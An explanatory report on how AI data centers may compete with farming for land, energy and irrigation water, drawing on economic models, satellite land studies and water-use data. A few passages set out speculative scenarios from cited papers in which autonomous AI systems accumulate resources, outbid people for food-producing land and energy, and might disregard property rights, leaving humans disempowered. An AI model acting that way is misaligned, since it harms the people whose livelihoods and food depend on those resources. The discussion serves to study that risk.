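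*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

No worker in this economy can charge more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Adding machines increases the supply of labor and lowers the wage. Investors respond by building more of the capital that workers and machines use, and in the simplest case the wage recovers.

Wages don't recover if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. As machines multiply, their owners bid up the price of land, real wages fall and landowners collect the gains. Korinek (2021) lists land and energy as the main scarce factors of this kind in the long run.

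A textbook formula, *Y* = *T*^0.2 × *L*^0.8, gives a sense of the effect's size. Here *Y* is output, *T* is land, and *L* is all labor, human and machine. Landowners receive 20% of income. If labor grows a hundredfold on the same land, output and rent per acre both rise about fortyfold, while the wage falls by 60%. Better technology could restore the wage if it produced 2.5 times as much from the same land and labor. If landowners received 5% of income instead of 20%, the wage would fall by only about a fifth, so the result depends heavily on how easily producers can do without land.

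Korinek and Stiglitz end the paper with a part they call more speculative, in which AI systems own resources and act for themselves. People and AI are in a "Malthusian race," named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that scarce food limits population. The amount of food and housing people need to raise children changes little over time, while AI systems get steadily more computing from each dollar spent on energy, silicon and aluminum. At first people gain from cheap AI labor, and the AI systems mostly use materials that people hardly miss. Later both compete for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what ordinary people can pay. Korinek and Stiglitz don't think this has to end in famine. The population might instead shrink because people have fewer children when they can't afford space and education for them.

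*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose out without any AI system deliberately seeking power. Markets serve people reasonably well today, according to the paper, because people do most of the work and most of the buying. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work instead, households have less to spend and companies have less reason to serve them. In the paper's worst case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains that people depend on shrink for lack of customers. Entertainment might be nearly free while necessities became unaffordable.

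### An acre of servers against an acre of corn

Oracle's Project Jupiter, a data center campus under construction in southern New Mexico, shows how much more data centers would be able to bid than farms. Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* (2026) puts it at 1,400 acres and 2.5 gigawatts, or about 1.8 megawatts per acre. As of October 2026, the developers had not started building the campus's power plant because they were still waiting for an air permit (Gentin 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

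If the campus ran at full power all year and its electricity cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill would be about $782,000 per acre. In its November forecast, the US Department of Agriculture projected an average corn yield of 179.6 bushels an acre and a price of $4.60 a bushel (AgriNews, *USDA projects tighter crop ending stocks*, 2026). That comes to $826 an acre before the costs of seed, fertilizer and fuel.

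No operator would keep paying the power bill without expecting to earn more than that. The operator can bid for land with whatever remains after all other costs. If that were only 1% of the power bill, it would be $7,800 an acre each year, more than nine times what the acre's entire corn crop would sell for. Corn would have to sell for about $4,350 a bushel for an acre of it to bring in as much as the campus spends on electricity per acre.

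Land is also a tiny part of the construction budget. Project Jupiter's promised $165 billion investment comes to about $118 million an acre.

No plausible food price would therefore keep a developer off a field it wanted. Most fields stay in crops because developers want so few of them. At Project Jupiter's density, 1% of US cropland would hold about 6,500 gigawatts of data centers, more than a hundred times the average load of all the world's data centers in 2025. A shortage of electricity would limit operators long before a shortage of building sites did.

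Generating that electricity could take far more land. Suppose a megawatt of solar panels covers seven acres and produces, on average, a quarter of its peak output.

| Use of one acre | Amount per year | Value per year | Multiple of corn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data center campus | 15,600 megawatt-hours used | $782,000 (power bill) | 950 |
| Solar farm | 310 megawatt-hours produced | $15,600 (sales at 5 cents) | 19 |
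| Corn | 179.6 bushels grown | $826 (sales) | 1 |

Solar developers also outbid corn growers for land, though by much less. Running Project Jupiter entirely on solar power would take about 70,000 acres of panels, fifty times the size of the campus, as well as batteries for the night. Gas and nuclear plants need much less land, so a very large AI industry's demand for farmland would depend mainly on how it got its power.

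### Would people still earn enough to eat?

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known objection in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but argues that people could still have well-paid jobs. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer does best by specializing in the work for which it gives up the least.

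In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute could earn $1,000 by doing an hour's work as a doctor or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 of value in that hour. Even though the AI is five times better than the human at medicine, the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, because the compute earns $1,000 more from engineering. Smith thinks cheaper compute wouldn't change this, because a richer society finds more valuable things to do with it.

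The comparative advantage argument works because compute is scarce and people don't need it to live. Smith points out that it fails if the scarce resource is one that people also need. Horses kept their comparative advantage at pulling things after the car arrived, but their owners found better uses for the city land and human care that horses required. He writes that people could lose out on energy in the same way if AI became valuable enough for its owners to bid up the price until others could not afford fuel or even food.

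His doctor example can be extended to show when AI would outbid the doctor for land and energy. If the land and energy that support the doctor for an hour could instead supply a tenth of that compute, they would earn $200 from AI engineering, the same as the doctor produces. If they could supply more than a tenth, the market would pay more for them than the doctor could. A commenter in the online discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok's defense of Smith's conclusion, similarly argues that once AI costs less to run than a person costs to keep alive, comparative advantage holds only in theory.

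Smith thinks AI may be a long way from outbidding food, because energy isn't the main obstacle to making more compute. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and households don't compete for chip factories. He may be right while chips are the bottleneck, but that protection would disappear if AI made chips cheap to produce.

Even when comparative advantage keeps people in work, it doesn't determine their wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains, as *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a forum post, argues. In an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), all fourteen human workers keep their jobs when AI firms enter the market, but specialists' wages fall by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' by 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30. AI also makes the product cheaper, which would help workers who buy it, but that doesn't lower the price of land.

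Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if the market wage is too low to feed workers, employers have no reason to hire at that wage, because the workers can't stay productive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate of a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. These figures can only be rough judgments, since nobody has data on such an economy. According to Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), evidence from today's labor market is mixed, though payroll data show falling early-career employment in the jobs most exposed to AI.

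### What higher food prices would do

Farmers respond to higher prices by planting more, irrigating more and using more fertilizer. Prices also affect what inventors work on. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if land became the main limit on the economy and producers could not easily replace it with machines, research would eventually concentrate on getting more out of each acre.

If corn became very expensive, buyers would also use the harvest differently. The USDA forecasts that the United States will use or export about 16.3 billion bushels of corn in the 2026–27 marketing year, with 37% going to livestock feed, 35% to ethanol and its byproducts, 20% to exports, and only about 8% to other food, seed and industrial uses. People could therefore cut back a lot on ethanol and meat before anyone had to eat less grain.

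Crops now used for fuel and animal feed can cushion the food supply only if drivers and meat eaters cut back. The ethanol mandate requires fuel suppliers to keep buying, and rich families can keep eating beef at prices that leave poor families without bread. Farmers also need energy to grow more on less land, especially for fertilizer, and they would have to compete with data centers for it. Higher food prices can offset a fixed loss of land, but they help much less if buyers of compute also keep raising their bids for energy.

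### Who owns the land and the machines

Whether people can afford food depends on their incomes as well as its price. If food prices triple, a family that spends a tenth of its income on food needs 20% more income to buy everything it bought before. A family that spends half its income on food needs its income to double. Rapid growth could easily raise incomes by 20%, and perhaps double them, but only for people who receive a share of it.

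People without wages could live on rent, dividends or government payments. Someone who owns farmland gets richer as demand for compute raises its price. Korinek and Stiglitz think the problem is easy to solve in principle, because a tax on land rent doesn't reduce the amount of land. A government could tax away the windfall, give it to people who lost wages and leave everyone better off. In their model, people go without because of who owns the land, even though the economy produces more than before.

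Smith gives two examples from outside AI of richer buyers taking resources that poorer neighbors needed. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

For compute to outbid food, someone must be able to keep buying it. Its revenue now comes from people and from companies that mostly sell to people, so much of it would disappear if households could no longer pay. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI companies might come to buy mainly from each other, until nearly all economic activity served AI operations. Korinek and Stiglitz reach the same result by supposing that AI systems accumulate resources for themselves. Without some such buyer, demand for compute would probably level off before it crowded out food on a large scale.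 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### Building where crops don't grow

Crops need soil, water and a mild enough climate, while servers mainly need power, cooling and a network connection. Developers are building Project Jupiter on scrub desert, not cropland, although local chile and pecan growers worry about its water use. Operators could also put solar panels and servers at sea or, at greater expense, in orbit. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that AI might overcome one resource limit after another in this way. They write that people use only about 0.1% of the energy Earth receives from the sun, though the true share is nearer 0.01%.

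The availability of other sites limits what an operator will pay for a field, but that limit can be very high. If building in a desert added 1% to the cost of a campus like Project Jupiter, the operator could pay up to $1.2 million an acre more for suitable farmland without spending more overall. Deserts would relieve the pressure on farmland only if they were almost as convenient to build on, or if governments kept developers off farmland.

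### Whether governments would step in

Smith doubts that most governments would let AI starve their citizens. Governments could limit the energy AI uses or tax its owners. He reposted the essay in 2026 with a preface saying that the real economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy. He wrote that laws should limit data centers, though perhaps not with the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

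Kulveit and colleagues are less confident. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their people, and a state that relied on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. Redistribution would keep people fed, but it would make them dependent on a government that no longer needed much from them. The Indian famine supports this worry, since the colonial government answered to Britain rather than to the people who were starving.

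Korinek and Stiglitz propose protecting people before that point. Since people already own land and other scarce resources, the law could forbid them to sell to AI systems, creating what Korinek and Stiglitz call a human "reservation." Otherwise people would be tempted to sell, because AI systems could earn more from the land and so offer more for it. Energy is used up as people consume it, so they would need permanent rights to a share of the supply, or an income that rose with the price of energy. The proposal assumes that AI systems would respect property rights, which Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge might not be true if the systems became far more intelligent than people.

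Rules of this kind work within one country. A tax on land rent in Iowa could support Americans who had lost their wages, but a family in a country that imports American grain would get nothing unless some of the money was sent abroad. The family would still pay more for food, and it has no vote in the United States.

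## How much farmland data centers and their power plants take

Masley had to guess how much land US data centers occupy. In the summer of 2026, pairs of satellite pictures that seemed to show data centers replacing forest spread on social media, and the argument over them led to one of the first attempts to measure that land. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov checked 42 of the largest US sites and found that they had taken about ten times as much farmland as forest.

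### What the land was before

About 60% of the land in 42 large data center campuses was cropland in 2018, counting pasture and hay as cropland, according to an analysis by Janosov, a geospatial data consultant. Another 26% was already developed, about 6% was forest, and about 6% was shrub or grassland. The campuses cover about 51 square kilometers, or 12,600 acres. Janosov began with a Business Insider database of roughly a thousand data centers, kept those whose estimated electricity use could reach 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, and merged neighboring buildings into campuses. He traced each campus by hand from satellite images and laid the outlines over a federal land cover map for 2018.

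Cropland's lead over developed land is smaller when counted by sites instead of acres. Cropland was the main cover at 19 sites and developed land at 17, so the farm sites are bigger on average. *Data Drain* (Gorey, 2025) describes one case of reuse, in which developers tore down AOL's old headquarters campus in northern Virginia to make room for three data centers.

Janosov also checked whether construction had cleared vegetation. Satellites measure greenness by comparing the near-infrared light that leaves reflect with the red light they absorb, which gives an index close to zero for concrete and about 0.9 for dense plants. He took one value a year from 2017 to 2026, always in the month when the area is greenest, and subtracted the value for the surrounding countryside so that a drought or a different season would not be mistaken for construction. At Hyperion, the campus that Meta is building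 in Richland Parish, Louisiana, the site stayed within about 0.15 of its surroundings through 2023. It was 0.43 below them in 2025 and 0.53 below in 2026, and the difference disappeared within about 250 meters of the edge. Nineteen of the 42 sites show a detectable break in greenness. Most of the others were probably built before 2017 or on ground that was already cleared.

The 60% depends a lot on Hyperion, which other measurements put at 9 to 11 square kilometers, about a fifth of Janosov's total. Without it, the cropland share would be about half. But the 2018 map makes the share too low for older sites, because a farm paved in 2012 shows up as developed land. Janosov's sample is also small, covering about 4% of the 300,000 acres that Masley attributes to all US data centers. It leaves out smaller data centers, most of which are in cities.

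*The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation's Agricultural Crisis* (Graddy-Lovelace, 2026) describes satellite research by Graddy-Lovelace and two colleagues on data centers of all sizes. Nearly one in five of those operating in late 2026 stand on land that was farmed or ranched in 2008. More than a third of those planned or under construction are on such land, and they would take tens of thousands of acres. These are shares of sites, so they don't conflict with Janosov's 60%. The two studies suggest that the share of farmland is higher for larger and newer data centers, as one would expect if the industry is running out of large urban parcels.

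A Washington Post satellite survey published in September 2026 showed hundreds of hyperscale sites under construction, many of them on former farmland or desert, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. CBS cites the research firm Cleanview's count of more than 1,300 operating US data centers, while Seets and Radde used a database that lists more than 3,000. Because these counts differ so much, acreage is a safer measure than the number of sites.

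### How big the campuses are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, traced three data center campuses from satellite images and checked the outlines against plans and press reports. Colossus, in Memphis, covers about 0.39 square kilometers (96 acres). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometers, which matches a reported 875 acres. Hyperion covers about 11 square kilometers (2,700 acres).

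Buildings take up only a small part of this land. At Abilene, the eight halls planned for computing equipment would fill about a tenth of the site, and substations, cooling equipment, roads and open ground account for the rest. Epoch AI's outlines follow the cleared land, so they measure lost cropland better than the area of the buildings would.

CoStar News' *The nation's biggest AI data centers are taking root* (2026) gives a smaller figure for Hyperion, 2,250 acres of former cotton, corn and soybean fields. Epoch AI also counts adjoining equipment that may stand on someone else's property, which could explain some of the gap. Louisiana bought 1,450 acres of the land, the Franklin Farm, in 2006, hoping to attract a car factory. No factory came, and the utility Entergy eventually offered the site to Meta. Meta did not break up a working family farm there, but the satellite record shows that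 the land was as green as neighboring land until construction began.

The Yamamoto family sold its 620-acre farm in Kuna, Idaho, for a project of up to 800 megawatts. Amazon's Project Rainier, one of the largest AI data centers in operation, opened in 2025 on 1,200 acres near New Carlisle, Indiana, according to AgriNews' *Economic Pulse* (2026).

The biggest plans are in Texas. The Texas Tribune reports that Project Matador in the Panhandle, Project Pacifico in Pecos County and a Meta project in El Paso will together use at least 16,000 acres. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, told the paper that companies are building on "our most valuable, most fertile farmland." That is a fair description of Richland Parish, Louisiana, which was named for its soil, but it poorly describes El Paso and Pecos County, which are desert where little grows without irrigation.

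### Against the ordinary loss of farmland

The United States lost about 2,000 acres of farmland and ranchland a day from 2001 to 2016, according to American Farmland Trust, a conservation group. Of the 11 million acres lost, nearly 7 million became low-density housing and 4.1 million became urban or highly developed land. At that rate, the country lost an area equal to all the cropland under Janosov's 42 campuses about every four days.

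The comparison flatters data centers, though, because 2,000 a day is both old and broad. Other measures of land loss give very different rates:

| Measure | Period | Acres a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All land leaving farms, for any reason | 2018–2025 | 9,700 |
| Farmland and ranchland to cities and low-density housing | 2001–2016 | 2,000 |
| Rural land of every kind, including forest, to development | 2017–2022 | 1,600–1,900 |
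| Cropland to development | 2017–2022 | 380 |

The first row comes from totals in Farm Policy News' *Number of U.S. Farms Shrank by 15,000 in 2025*, and much of the land it counts is still fields or woods. The last two rows come from the federal land inventory, as the Arkansas Farm Bureau reports it. Development has slowed a good deal since the mid-1990s, when it peaked at about 5,900 acres a day.

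The last row is the most relevant to crops, and it shows 687,000 acres of cropland developed in five years. If US data centers add 45 gigawatts by 2030, as Masley's forecast implies, and 60% of the new land is cropland, they would take about 16,000 acres of cropland a year at his upper figure of 3 acres per megawatt. That is 12% of the present rate of cropland development. But the campuses now being built use much less land per megawatt. The Kuna project needs about 0.8 acres per megawatt and Project Jupiter in New Mexico about 0.6, which would reduce the share to 2 or 3%. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because Janosov's cropland includes pasture and the inventory's doesn't.

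Data centers could become a noticeable cause of cropland development, though well behind housing, and would still take a tiny share of the country's 364 million acres of cropland. In Texas, more than 1.8 million acres moved out of agriculture between 2017 and 2022, and the three big projects equal about 16 days of loss at that rate. The local effect can be greater because each project takes its land in one block in one county.

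Measurements outside the United States are scarce. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), which is typical of the international work, models where AI data centers could go worldwide. It uses industrial land prices from market reports in countries such as Australia and from property listings in parts of Europe. These prices are a sensible basis for estimating what a company would pay, but they can't show what grew on the land before.

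About 80% of Britain's data centers are in the area around London that the utility Thames Water serves, Gorey reports, and developers have proposed about 100 more. If each new one took 300 acres, the average in Janosov's sample of very large American sites, together they would cover roughly 30,000 acres. Even this high estimate equals only about 0.07% of Britain's roughly 42 million acres of farmland. Nearly all of those acres would be around London, where land is already expensive.

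### Land for electricity

None of the acreage so far includes off-site power plants. Whether they matter depends almost entirely on the fuel.

Gas power needs the least land for the plant itself. In *Data center land use issues are fake*, Masley estimates about 0.05 acres per megawatt, so a gas plant for a 1,000-megawatt data center would take about 50 acres. A nuclear station usually occupies about a square mile (640 acres) for every 1,000 megawatts, and much of that is an empty buffer.

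Solar farms need far more land, partly because the sun doesn't shine all day. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists two that are linked to data centers. Apple's Radian project in Texas takes 2,300 acres for 300 megawatts, and the planned Mosey project in Nevada takes about 3,500 acres for 500. That is 7 to 8 acres per megawatt of peak output. If average output is a quarter of the peak, each megawatt of steady demand needs about 28 to 31 acres. Masley's lower estimate, 1,500 to 2,000 square miles for 450 terawatt-hours a year, works out to 19 to 25 acres.

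A study by the Houston Advanced Research Center and the University of Houston found that powering Texas data centers with wind would take four times as much land as with solar and 42 times as much as with gas, Gorey reports.

Here is what those figures imply for a data center that draws a steady 1,000 megawatts:

| Use | Acres | Can farming continue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The campus itself | 500–800 | No |
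| Gas plant | 50 | No |
| Nuclear plant | About 700 | Not on the site itself |
| Solar farm | 19,000–31,000 | Some grazing, few crops |
| Wind farm | 75,000–125,000 | Yes, on nearly all of it |

The gas row is the least reliable. If the Texas study is right that wind takes 42 times as much land as gas, the figure for gas should be about 1,800 to 3,000 acres, not 50. The Texas study probably includes land for wells and pipelines, while Masley's figure covers only the plant, since differences in plant design could hardly explain so large a gap. Wells would rarely be on the same farms as the data center, but they take up land elsewhere.

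Even at the higher figure, gas takes about a tenth as much land as solar. A data center that got only a tenth of its electricity from solar would need 1,900 to 3,100 acres of panels, several times the size of its campus. The effect on farmland also depends on where the panels go. Mosey would stand on public desert land and take no land from farmers. The federal inventory doesn't list solar as a separate use, so it can't be used to look up how much cropland solar has taken so far.

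Wind power's land use is the hardest to describe with a single number. Turbines have to stand far apart, so a wind farm covers a large area, but the towers and access roads occupy a small percentage of it, and farmers plant or graze the rest. A total for "lost farmland" that adds the full area of wind farms to data center acreage therefore consists mostly of land that is still being farmed.

Google's planned data center project near Hereford, Texas, has four phases. The first would take 3,700 acres for the data center, already more than Hyperion, plus an unstated amount of land for a solar and wind farm to power it. Chris Grotegut, a local rancher who isn't worried about the project, thinks it will eventually cover more than 180,000 acres. He made that guess after a community meeting, and Google has not given such a figure. The guess isn't absurd, because a wind farm of that size could supply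 a steady 1,400 to 2,400 megawatts, about what one very large campus draws. Cattle could graze under most of it. Few crops could grow if solar panels covered the same area, but the panels could supply a steady 5,800 to 9,500 megawatts. Even that output is less than the 11,000 megawatts or more that the developer Fermi America could provide at its planned campus near Amarillo, according to CoStar News.

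Google told residents that it also plans to turn large areas of the land at Hereford into grassland to balance its water use with the supply. That land would still count as agricultural in federal statistics, as pasture, but it would no longer grow irrigated corn or cotton.

### Do purchases raise the price of farmland?

Higgins and Nelson argue that offers to a few landowners raise prices across a county. Testing this properly requires records of many sales, and the economists who have such records have so far studied houses rather than farmland.

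Data center companies tend to pick places that are already growing, so simply comparing places with and without data centers would overstate their effect on growth. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to correct for this with a shift-share design, which predicts each area's data center growth from the industry's national growth and the area's earlier characteristics. They found lasting increases in employment and house prices, and a later rise in electricity prices.

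*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, Liu's 2026 Princeton thesis on Virginia and Texas, compared homes within 1.5 miles of a new data center with homes 5 to 10 miles away. The average effect on prices was too small to tell apart from zero, though Liu thinks the average hides differences between cases. In northern Virginia, the researcher Keith Waters found higher prices nearer the data centers, according to the Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025).

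These findings conflict less than they seem to. If a data center raises home prices across a whole county, prices rise both one mile and seven miles away, and Liu's comparison would miss the increase. The Virginia pattern may exist only because data centers and expensive houses are both close to jobs and good infrastructure.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to farmland. House prices rise because workers arrive with wages to spend, but a field's price depends on what its crops earn and on the chance that a developer will want it. That chance would jump when news of a project gets out, long before the completion date that Liu used. It could fall again once the project has used up the spare capacity on the local transmission line, because the next developer would have to look elsewhere. A field beside a finished data center could therefore sell for less than it would have two years earlier.

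Nobody appears to have published a study of farm sales that could detect this, so the evidence consists of offers, asking prices and professional opinion. American Farm Bureau Federation's *Farmland Values Climb to New Highs as Cash Rents Hold Near Records* puts the average value of US farm real estate at $4,500 an acre in 2026. In Indiana, the campaigner who told Nargi about offers of $90,000 considers $20,000 a low bid and $40,000 a starting point, though she calls this an educated guess.

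Landowners, now including those in farming areas, are trying to sell sites for several times what they are worth, Andy Cvengros of the property firm JLL said in a webcast quoted by CoStar News. Near the Project Matador site outside Amarillo, Jennifer Elsik learned about the development when strangers began calling with offers to buy her family's century-old farm "for speculation." In *Data Centers Reshape Farmland Values Across the Southeast* (Burnette 2026), Daniel Boring of the American Society of Farm Managers and Rural Appraisers explains how new infrastructure adds value to rural land. An appraiser's opinion carries some weight because lenders rely on appraisals, but it is not a measurement.

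National figures also can't show how much data centers affect farmland prices. Farm real estate values rose 3.4% in 2026, the sixth annual increase in a row, and are up nearly 44% since 2020. Data centers can't have caused much of that increase, since only 13% of those operating in early 2026 were in rural areas. They could still have raised prices a lot in some places without noticeably changing the national average.

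It may take years to find out how data centers affect nearby farmland prices. The Arkansas Farm Bureau notes that owners expect to sell or give away less than 5% of farmland over the next five years, so perhaps a handful of farms change hands near any one site in a year, and developers' nondisclosure agreements will hide some of the prices. Rents would be quicker to study, because many leases come up for renewal every year. Nationally, cash rents held near record levels in 2026 while land values kept climbing. That is roughly what one would expect if buyers were paying for something other than this year's crop, but it also happened in earlier land booms that didn't involve data centers.

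## What data centers do to irrigation water

A data center can affect fields miles away by using the water that irrigates them. Operators publish little about their water use, and the best collection of figures covers 65 facilities. The typical one withdraws about as much water as a hundred-acre cornfield, and the largest as much as a few thousand acres of corn.

### What 65 facilities use

Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute, a California water research group, took their figures from Google's and Microsoft's sustainability reports and a dataset by Han and colleagues. The median facility withdrew 44.3 million gallons in a year, or about 121,000 gallons a day. The mean was 436,000 gallons a day because a few sites withdrew far more than the rest. Withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day.

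Thirty-six of the facilities also reported how much water they discharged. The median facility among them consumed 74% of the water it withdrew, with a range of 10% to 94%. Drinking water made up 76% of all water withdrawn, and the rest included recycled water and seawater.

These figures cover facilities around the world, most of them owned by the biggest technology companies, and a "facility" may be one building or a whole campus. None of the sources gives a site's size in megawatts, so a county considering a proposal can't scale the figures to fit it.

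Industry representatives often say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study from Virginia. Among the 65 facilities, 91% used more than the average for large US offices, and the median used 6.7 times as much. Both claims can be true, because the Virginia study covers all kinds of data centers in one state, and the 65 facilities are probably much larger than average.

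### The same water on corn

Irrigated corn on the Texas High Plains received an average of 15.3 inches of irrigation in 2021, according to the High Plains Water District's *2021 Results Irrigation Assessment Program*. The district measured 1,239 acres of corn on farms that had volunteered. Rain supplied another 15.9 inches, and the fields yielded 197 bushels an acre.

Fifteen inches on one acre is about 415,000 gallons. The district's sample is small, so the table also uses the national average for all irrigated crops, 1.5 feet (18 inches), from a 2023 government survey reported in The Packer's *USDA reports decline in irrigated farmland*.

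| Data center | Withdrawal (million gallons a year) | Acres of corn at 15.3 inches | Acres at 18 inches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of the 65 | 44.3 | 107 | 91 |
| Mean of the 65 | 159 | 383 | 325 |
| Largest of the 65 | 1,410 | 3,400 | 2,900 |
| Meta's site at Los Lunas, New Mexico | 69.5 | 167 | 142 |

Comparing withdrawals is fair here, because data centers and irrigated fields consume a similar share of them.

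At USDA's forecast price of $4.60 a bushel, the corn from 107 acres would sell for about $97,000. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts spends about $44 million a year on electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Its owner could pay many times what the water is worth to a corn grower with little effect on the data center's total costs.

The Los Lunas row comes from slides by Nat Chakeres, general counsel to New Mexico's state engineer, the official who administers water rights there. The site covers 537 acres and uses an average of 213 acre-feet a year, or 0.4 per acre, about a quarter of what the average irrigated acre in the United States receives. A data center that replaces irrigated fields can therefore leave more water for its neighbors, but one built on scrub or rain-fed land adds a new use of water.

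In the baseline projection by Han and colleagues, US data centers withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons of water in 2030. That is enough to irrigate 190,000 to 360,000 acres of corn, and equals 0.3% to 0.6% of the 81 million acre-feet of irrigation water that farmers applied in 2023. Data centers would have to grow many times larger than projected before their cooling water affected the national harvest.

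### The hottest days

Water engineers size pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. They divide that day's withdrawal by the average day's to get the peaking factor. Han and colleagues estimate that this factor is 3 to 10 for data centers, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for a water utility's other customers combined.

Cooley and Shimabuku put the ratio of peak to average daily water use at data centers between 3 and 30. The 30 comes from one planned hyperscale data center in Wisconsin, which would average about 23,000 gallons a day but has requested up to 700,000. It would need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year and would use about as much water annually as 20 acres of corn, yet the utility would have to keep 700,000 gallons a day available. Operators often request more than they expect to need, so the true peak may be lower.

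Cooling methods that save water over the year can raise peak use relative to the average. Cooling towers evaporate water in every season, and Han and colleagues put the peaking factor (peak use divided by average use) for one set in Phoenix at about 2.2 or more. Many newer sites use outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. One in Iowa used 4.3 times its average in its peak month and an estimated 6.45 times or more on its peak day. That site was its water utility's largest customer in 2024 and 2025.

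Those hot days come when corn needs the most water and rivers are often low. A farmer who spread the 15.3 inches evenly over a 100-day season would use about 4,150 gallons an acre each day. On a day when the median data center used six times its daily average, it would take as much water as 175 acres of corn, compared with 107 acres based on its annual total.

Water systems in small towns have little spare capacity. The most recent national survey, from 2006, found that systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 0.84 million gallons a day more than their peak demand. A 100-megawatt computing load with evaporative cooling needs roughly 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. Han and colleagues argue that the shortage of spare capacity is similar now or worse. They estimate that data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity between 2024 and 2030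 if they use water as intensively as in 2024. By comparison, New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million. If the industry cut its water use per unit of computing by 10% a year, the need would fall to 227 to 604 million.

Some data center operators pay for new water capacity. In Newton County, Georgia, officials expect water rates to rise 33% over two years unless they find outside funding, compared with the usual rise of about 2% a year. Data centers are one of several causes. Farmers who pump their own irrigation water wouldn't pay the higher rates, but a dairy or vegetable packer on town water would.

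New water sources can also take 20 years to bring into service, according to Han and colleagues. One Virginia county would have to find new sources before it could raise a data center's allocation from 2 to 8 million gallons a day, and according to its own records, the expansion would limit the water left for other localities.

### Texas in 2040

Data centers could account for 3% to 9% of Texas's water use by 2040, up from less than 1% now, according to UT Austin News' *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas*. The estimate includes the water that power plants use to generate the data centers' electricity. It comes from *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a white paper by COMPASS, a University of Texas research group that works with industry and government.

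COMPASS combined three levels of growth with different cooling efficiencies and mixes of power plants. On average across the scenarios, data centers use 224 billion gallons in 2030 and 346 billion in 2040. The 9% figure requires both the fastest growth and a grid that relies heavily on coal, gas and nuclear plants. The fastest-growth scenarios assume 70 to 110 gigawatts of data centers in Texas alone, while all the world's data centers together drew an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025. The top of the range is possible, but it would take an exceptional amount of construction in one state.

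The Houston Advanced Research Center projects that data centers will use 29 to 161 billion gallons in 2030, or at most 2.7% of the state's water use, according to WaterWorld's *Texas data center expansion poses emerging risks to water resources, report finds*. Even its highest figure is below the COMPASS average for that year. COMPASS had no measurements from Texas operators, so neither group can check its model against metered use.

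Irrigation will remain the largest use of water in all of these cases. The state's water plan projects that it will fall from 3,078 billion gallons in 2025 to 2,834 billion in 2040, a drop of 244 billion. On the COMPASS average, data centers' use rises by about 300 billion gallons over the same years, which would leave no surplus from shrinking irrigation for the state's cities. Much of the increase would occur at power plants, which may be far from irrigated land, so it would not necessarily come from farmers' water.

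### A sod farm's water right in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI campus in New Mexico's southern desert, got its water by buying a sod farm's right to pump 2,400 acre-feet of groundwater a year. Elizabeth Anderson, the state engineer, said in an NPR story that the developers are only putting an existing right to a new use and "it's not gonna be taking water away from farmers."

Opponents answer that the farm didn't use its whole right. Colin Cox, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that opposes the project, asked whether the unused part is "just water on paper." The farm pumped an average of 1,528 acre-feet a year over the past ten years, according to the group's court filing, *Emergency Verified Petition for Writ of Mandamus and Request for Stay* (2026). If Jupiter pumped the full 2,400, the aquifer would lose 872 acre-feet a year more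 than it has been losing, although no official had granted new water.

The developers say they will use less water than the sod farm historically did. An early report put the need at a million gallons a day (about 1,120 acre-feet a year). Oracle then replaced the planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which use far less water, and now says the data center and fuel cells together will need about 11 million gallons, recycled in closed loops. Even the early figure is below the sod farm's average, so the full size of the water right matters mainly if the campus expands or its owners sell the spare water.

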